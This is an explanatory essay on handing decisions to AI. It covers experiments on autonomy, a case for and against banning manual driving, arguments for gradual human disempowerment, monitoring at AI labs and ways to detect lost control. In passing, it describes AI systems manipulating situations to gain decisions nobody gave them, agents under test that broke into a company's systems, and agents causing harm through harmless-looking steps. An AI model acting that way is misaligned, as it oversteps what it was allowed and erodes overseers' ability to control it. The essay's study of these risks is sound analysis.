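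*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, on hiring and forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI or to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more to the AI. This suggests that some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is reluctance to hand over a decision to anyone. People may have delegated more to the AI because they see software as having no will of its own and forget about the company that controls it.

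How the software chooses seems to matter too. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, reports that most participants were happy to let an algorithm pick the lottery with the highest expected value. Clearly fewer would use one that tried to work out what they would have chosen themselves. The car that picks lunch also tries to work out what its passengers would choose, so they may resist it more than software that only steers.

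In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people's preferences didn't match performance. Those who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them often said they wanted to stay in control. But autonomy was proposed as an explanation only after the results were known, and distrust could also explain some of them.

Not everyone prefers to make their own decisions. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found the preference widespread in nine countries, but with stark differences between them. In a German experiment, *The Value of Choice*, participants could take a preselected lottery or choose between two others. The average participant would have paid to avoid the extra choice, though about 41% valued having it. The German results may be compatible with the others, because participants who took the preselected lottery weren't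 handing their decision to anybody, and people can dislike making another choice but dislike having someone else make it for them even more.

### What a preference for choosing proves

These experiments show that comparing outcomes alone misses the value people place on choosing. If a pension company's software earns its customers 2% more but takes away a choice that they value at 5%, the customers are worse off by their own standards. Even someone who cares only about well-being should count that loss. But the same reasoning favours delegation when the improvement is large. If the 5% applied to real decisions, the average person would give up a choice for anything much more than a 5% gain. It may not apply, because it comes from choices between nearly equal lotteries, where much less is at stake than in decisions that people's lives depend on.

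Preferring to make a decision also doesn't give someone the right to make it. A judge may enjoy deciding who goes to jail, but that gives her no claim against the defendant. Nor do people lose a right because they don't care about it. The 27.1% who would pay to avoid choosing a lottery are still entitled to vote and to appeal against a tax bill.

*Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, provides better evidence about what people think others are owed. Participants compared sets of options as outside observers with nothing to gain, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, so the idea isn't confined to philosophers. However, a majority can be wrong about what people owe one another, and the survey doesn't show how much worse an outcome must be before freedom stops being worth it.

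### Freedom gained by delegating

Defenders of delegation can appeal to freedom too. Choosing to delegate is a way of directing one's own life, and most people do it when they leave their savings to a fund manager or order the set menu. Making the 27.1% choose their own lottery out of respect for their preferences would override what they prefer. If the passenger understands what the car will decide, could have refused, and can take the decision back, she has little to complain about.

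Human officials can also dominate people. A benefits officer who can refuse a claim because she dislikes the claimant's tone has the sort of power Pettit objects to, and software applying a published rule would remove that power. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting human discretion protects minorities. Zarsky also argues that some people may prefer human officials because they expect the officials' biases to favour them. Danaher doesn't fully accept the argument, because designers can build the same biases into software.

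Automating decisions also moves power to someone else. If software replaces 500 benefits officers, whoever can change its settings has power over all of their claimants at once. Claimants are less dominated than before only if that person has to publish changes and a court or legislature can reverse them. Robodebt's victims found that a government can apply the same rule to everyone and still be very hard to challenge.

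The strongest reply is that mistakes take freedom away. A man wrongly jailed for three months loses nearly all his self-direction for that time and is under his guards' power. If an algorithm achieved even half of the bail study's upper estimate for reducing jailing, a court that jails 1,000 people a year could release about 200 of them with no increase in crime. Defendants would lose some participation if they couldn't understand the score, and perhaps some of the respect that a human judge owes them, but probably few of the 200 would choose jail to keep those things. The court could also avoid much of this loss by using a simple score with stated reasons, even if it were slightly less accurate.

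Consent can settle most disputes about lunch or savings, because the person who accepts the system also bears most of the consequences. It can't settle disputes about bail, because the decision affects both the defendant and anyone he might attack, and neither can consent for the other. When the state imposes a decision, people's protection has to come from published aims, reasons, a right of appeal and the power to vote out whoever chose the system.

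### Should people lose the right to drive?

Driving is a hard case because drivers are making a decision about their own lives and also imposing a risk on every cyclist they pass.

At the human crash rate in Waymo's figures, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would have a serious-injury crash about once in 500 years, which hardly seems a reason to take away his keys. But a city with a million such drivers would have about 2,000 more serious crashes a year than if Waymo's cars drove the same miles. (This counts a crash between two cars twice, and assumes that Waymo's record would hold everywhere.)

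The driver can accept the risk to himself, but the cyclist hasn't accepted the risk he poses to her. If he hits her and she can never walk again, she loses far more self-direction than he would have lost by becoming a passenger. A ban on manual driving would protect the freedom of people whom drivers would otherwise injure, so it can't be dismissed as trading freedom for safety.

Drivers could reasonably object that a ban would treat sober, careful people like drunk drivers, and that it would be the most restrictive of several remedies. Cities could first require automatic braking, speed limiters and devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car. If these prevented 80% of the 2,000 extra crashes, a ban would prevent the other 400, or one a year for every 2,500 people who had to stop driving.

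Some people would lose an activity they enjoy as well as a means of transport. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing tasks to AI agents, suggests that people value some activities for the experience of doing them, whatever the result. Driving is surely one of these for many people. Private tracks could preserve the pleasure of driving, much as people still ride horses, but not the ability to get in a car and go somewhere without asking a company.

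That dependence is a problem of domination, because after a ban on manual driving a few companies might be able to refuse a passenger, raise the fare or record every journey. The legislature would at least have to require these companies to carry everyone, limit their use of travel records, and give people a quick way to appeal a refusal. Letting people own driverless cars would also help, if the manufacturer couldn't disable them at will.

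Driverless cars can also give self-direction on the road to people who have never had it, such as blind people. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars but a much weaker one for banning human driving, because a blind passenger can take a driverless taxi whether or not her neighbours still drive.

The present evidence covers only surface streets in a few cities and doesn't justify a general ban on human driving. A first restriction would be easiest to defend in a city centre with many pedestrians and other ways to get around. Researchers could compare the change in injuries to people outside the car with the change in a similar district where people could still drive using the best safety aids. They could also count refused rides and journeys that residents gave up, to measure how much freedom of movement people lost.

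Similar trials could test some fears about delegating personal choices. Half of a group of volunteers could let software choose their meals or investments for a year while the other half chose for themselves. If those who delegated were then less able than the others to say what they wanted, or rarely went back to making a decision themselves when that would have suited them, their original consent would seem to protect their freedom less.

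No trial could determine whether 2,500 people should give up driving to prevent one serious crash a year. Two people could accept every figure and still disagree, because one gives more weight to the driver's freedom to decide and the other to the cyclist's freedom from a risk she never chose. If a legislature sets the limit after a public argument, the losing side knows why it lost and can campaign to change the law. Drivers and cyclists would both lose this freedom to challenge the limit if traffic software set it by minimising injuries, even if the software chose the same number.

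## What changes when delegation spreads to many decisions?

A city that lets software set one speed limit can take the job back next week. Taking back control is harder if software also times the traffic lights, dispatches the ambulances and plans the bus routes, and the people who used to do those jobs have left.

Decisions to delegate can each be sensible but together produce a result nobody would choose. Suppose a region has 20 hospitals with five radiologists each, and every hospital can buy software that reads scans better than they do. A hospital that lets its radiologists go saves their salaries, and if the software fails, it can borrow five of the 95 at the other hospitals. But if all 20 hospitals do this in the same year, the region has no radiologists to lend, and a failure that hit every hospital's software at once would stop scan reading across the region.

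A health authority could prevent this by making some hospitals keep their staff. The larger worry is that widespread delegation could weaken the authorities, voters and courts that would otherwise correct such mistakes.

### Five steps to losing control

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), a page on a research group's wiki, records a version of this worry. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.) It begins with the car, which people may soon be at a disadvantage if they drive themselves, and suggests that the same could happen wherever people now use judgment. The argument has five steps:

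1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions will therefore probably go to AI systems, where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

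The first step is true of some tasks, such as driving on surface streets in a few cities, but it can't be true of choosing public aims, because that choice has no correct answer. However, AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if machines are only cheaper or faster, which is much easier to achieve.

The second step assumes that people hand decisions to whoever makes them best. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants delegated fully to an AI in only 12.2% of 392 trials. They checked its work in 58.7% and rejected its help in 29.1%. Even when they rated their trust in it as high, they kept control 79.3% of the time. These participants had no competitors, though, and a company that checks everything may lose business to one that doesn't. Cost can also matter more than competence, as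 when the Australian government delegated decisions to Robodebt, software that was worse at making them than people were.

The third step mostly doesn't apply to narrow systems. A program that only reads scans cannot take over the hospital's budget, however well it reads them. A general model that can send emails and run code has many more opportunities to do so.

The fourth step is wrong to measure control by the number of decisions. Grab's software matches drivers and riders over seven million times a day. A legislature may pass only a few hundred laws a year, but one of them could ban ride-hailing. AI Impacts records a similar counterargument, that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while doing what they want.

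An argument that delegation leads to lost control must also show that people can no longer change the rules or take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important aims and have no realistic way of getting it back, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough.

The last step doesn't necessarily follow either, because people have often governed one another terribly and a system with good aims might do better. But if its aims turned out to be bad, people who had lost control would have no way to correct them.

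### Why people might not be able to take decisions back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) tries to supply the missing premise. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power or suddenly becomes much more capable. Companies, officials and voters would only have to keep following their ordinary incentives.

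Competition is one reason. A company that insists on slow human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and the disadvantage grows as machines get faster. Suppose a project needs 90 hours of work that software can take over and 10 hours of human approval:

| Speed of the software | Hours of work | Hours of approval | Total hours | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 times |
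| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 12 times |

The approval may be just as valuable in every row, but it takes up 10% of the project's time in the first row and 92% in the last. A manager who refused to drop it for a small gain in speed may find it hard to keep when dropping it would make the project twelve times as fast.

AI companies show some signs of this pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and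 people read about 50 of them.

Reading one flagged record in 2,000 could still be enough if the monitors work well, since system-level control doesn't require people to see each case. Pistillo and colleagues also find that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other function. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, although the report's summary suggests companies are increasingly delegating release decisions too. Software companies can automate their own work more easily than a hospital or a court can, so they may be a poor guide to how fast delegation will spread elsewhere.

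A law can remove the competitive penalty for keeping human checks by requiring the same checks of every company. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more the checks cost, the more companies gain by evading them, and a country that requires them may fall behind one that doesn't.

Institutions might also stop needing people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between deliberate influence, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and the influence people have simply because institutions can't work without them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it. About 60% of American national income pays for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to keep those people educated and reasonably content.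 Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

The best evidence that widespread delegation could reduce people's influence comes from countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues say that this can make them less responsive to citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. People might not notice their influence shrinking if they were getting richer and public services were improving at the same time.

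Finally, people could lose some of their ability to correct these problems. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters get the government to tax AI companies and share out the money. The payments lift voters out of poverty, but voters now rely on the government for income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying against further corrections.

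People may lose the ability to take over from software before it has replaced them. If students expect software to read scans in ten years, few will train as radiologists now. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar cycle, in which institutions treat human judgment as a bottleneck and delegate more, people lose skills, and they become less able to contest the systems' decisions.

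An official may keep the formal power to reject an AI system's decision but have no good reason to use it. Perrault, in *The relationship between advanced AI systems and humans in 2075*, imagines a doctor who finds a diagnosis strange but knows that the system does better alone than with a doctor's help. The sensible choice is to approve the diagnosis. If every doctor does so, nobody is really checking the diagnoses, even though a doctor has signed each one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of the same problem when AI agents pass parts of a task to other agents, leaving the person at the top with authority in name only.

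### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that it would leave everyone powerless. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their human owners, and governments can tax it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies would also have excellent AI advisers, who would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects that either a few people would end up with most of the power, or the real cause of the trouble would be misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

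This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to most people. If a benefits claimant can't challenge a decision, it doesn't help them that a dozen company owners could change it.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be very good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That time helps only if someone notices the problem while they can still act, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could go undetected until people have given up their authority.

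Good advice might not protect people either, if they come to rely on it too much. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns the central loop of Kulveit and colleagues' argument into a mathematical model. The modelled system can only give advice, but it optimises something other than its user's power to choose, and the user's reliance on the advice changes over time. Whether restricting a system to advice keeps the user in control then has to be proved rather than assumed. A model like this can make the argument more precise, but it can't be used to determine how quickly real people's reliance grows.

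*Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that the process could start before AI works alone. People working without AI will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values that people wouldn't have chosen on their own, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, and treat people almost as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects conflict, reversals and large differences between countries instead of a smooth decline.

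People sometimes take back decisions they have delegated. Residents of Flint got their city to stop using software to find defective pipes, although the software was better at finding them. But the machine-breakers didn't stop the looms, and the writers won limits on AI while the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force when employers no longer need the strikers. Jedlička's examples are therefore good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that resistance will keep working.

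The 2026 post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions today serve people well enough for correction to work, which it argues the paper relies on. If they don't, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to protect it.

### Does narrowness contain the danger?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He argues that systems lacking one of the three are much easier to control, which is a reason to worry less about narrow ones. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but has little autonomy or generality. A driverless taxi acts by itself but can only drive. A chatbot that just answers questions is general but can't carry out its own suggestions. *What are AGI and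 superintelligence?*, also from Keep the Future Human, lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as an example of tool AI, the kind Aguirre wants companies to build.

Narrowness limits what one system can do. A driverless taxi with a bad objective may drive badly, but it can't persuade the city council to abolish buses. Narrowness protects much less against gradual disempowerment, because a thousand narrow systems could replace a thousand kinds of worker even if none of the systems is general. People have usually moved to other jobs when machines took over narrow tasks, and they could do so again if the machines leave enough jobs that people can do.

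Narrow systems can also do damage together that none of them would do alone. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within about 20 more. American regulators later reported that an investment company had been using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the level of the stock market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

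The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how many contracts the market could absorb. This proxy failed when other programs began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. If such reselling raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the selling program would sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even though there were no new buyers. Researchers still disagree about how much this program contributed to the crash, and prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders. But none of the programs involved needed to be general or have a crash as its goal.

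Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher whom Conn interviewed, used algorithmic trading as an example of events too fast for people to control. That is true of individual trades, but people had written a rule beforehand that helped end the crash by automatically pausing trading on the futures exchange for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. The rule applied to the whole market because checking each program separately wouldn't have revealed what the programs would do together.

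Narrowness also provides less protection when a company gives a narrow job to a general model, because the job doesn't limit what the model can do. A chess program can only output chess moves, but a general AI agent used to compare suppliers may be able to search the web, write programs and send messages. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

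Joshua Greene expected this problem with flexible systems, because instructions always leave some assumptions unstated. He asked Conn, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

One option is to delegate a set of actions instead of a goal. A prescription service could run on a very general model but accept only three outputs from it: renew, refuse or refer to a doctor. The model might still choose badly among them, but it couldn't prescribe a new drug or write to the patient's employer. This works only if the model can't get around the restriction. It also suits jobs with a few possible answers much better than open-ended ones such as running a marketing campaign.

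For more open-ended jobs, people can delegate the work but keep authority over its most serious consequences, a distinction that also appears in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) had 20 students use a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. The students were happy to give it wide freedom when it offered advice or when little was at stake, but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. The study was small, but it suggests that a good result doesn't settle whether the user authorised the action. Requiring approval for serious actions can also fail, because someone has to predict which actions are serious, and an agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

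### How to detect the process

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend unsupervised, and how complicated laws become. Raw totals of AI decisions would mislead, because one ride-hailing company's decisions would outnumber those of all the country's courts. It would be better to measure each kind of consequential decision separately, starting with the share that takes effect without human approval.

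Formal approvals can mislead too. Suppose an agency says that officials approve all 10,000 of its benefit decisions, but they approve 9,000 of them within five seconds. The share of decisions made without meaningful approval is probably nearer 90% than zero. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and planting errors for them to catch.

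A second measure is how well an institution can run without the system. A hospital could switch off its scan-reading software for a day every few months and count how many urgent scans its staff read on time, keeping the software ready in case they fell behind. The health authority would also need to test several hospitals at once, because each of the 20 hospitals in the example would pass if tested alone and allowed to borrow radiologists from the others. If the region needed 40 radiologists to handle urgent scans, the authority could stop cuts before fewer than 40 remained.

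The third is how long it would take to reverse a delegation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes the time until a person acknowledges a problem from the time until that person is in competent control. The same distinction applies to whole institutions. A hospital can cancel its software contract in a day, but training a new radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school. Reversal might therefore take a week if the old staff are still there, but ten years if they have left.

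*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, proposes keeping a register of what a team has delegated, why, and how well it has gone. It also says teams should be able to take work back without stigma, because pressure to be productive tends to shift work toward AI. A government could keep a similar register for courts, hospitals and welfare agencies, and record how long each delegation would take to reverse. AI companies would be harder to include because they disclose such information voluntarily and each choose their own measures, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who want the US government to set a common standard.

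A rising share of decisions made without human approval wouldn't by itself show that people were losing control, because they could still change their minds if institutions kept passing their switch-off tests and reversal times stayed short. It would be much more worrying if reversal times lengthened year after year while error rates fell, because better results would give institutions a reason to delegate more just as taking decisions back became harder. None of these figures would measure voters' influence, so researchers should also count how often public pressure led a government to change or withdraw a system, as it did in Flint.
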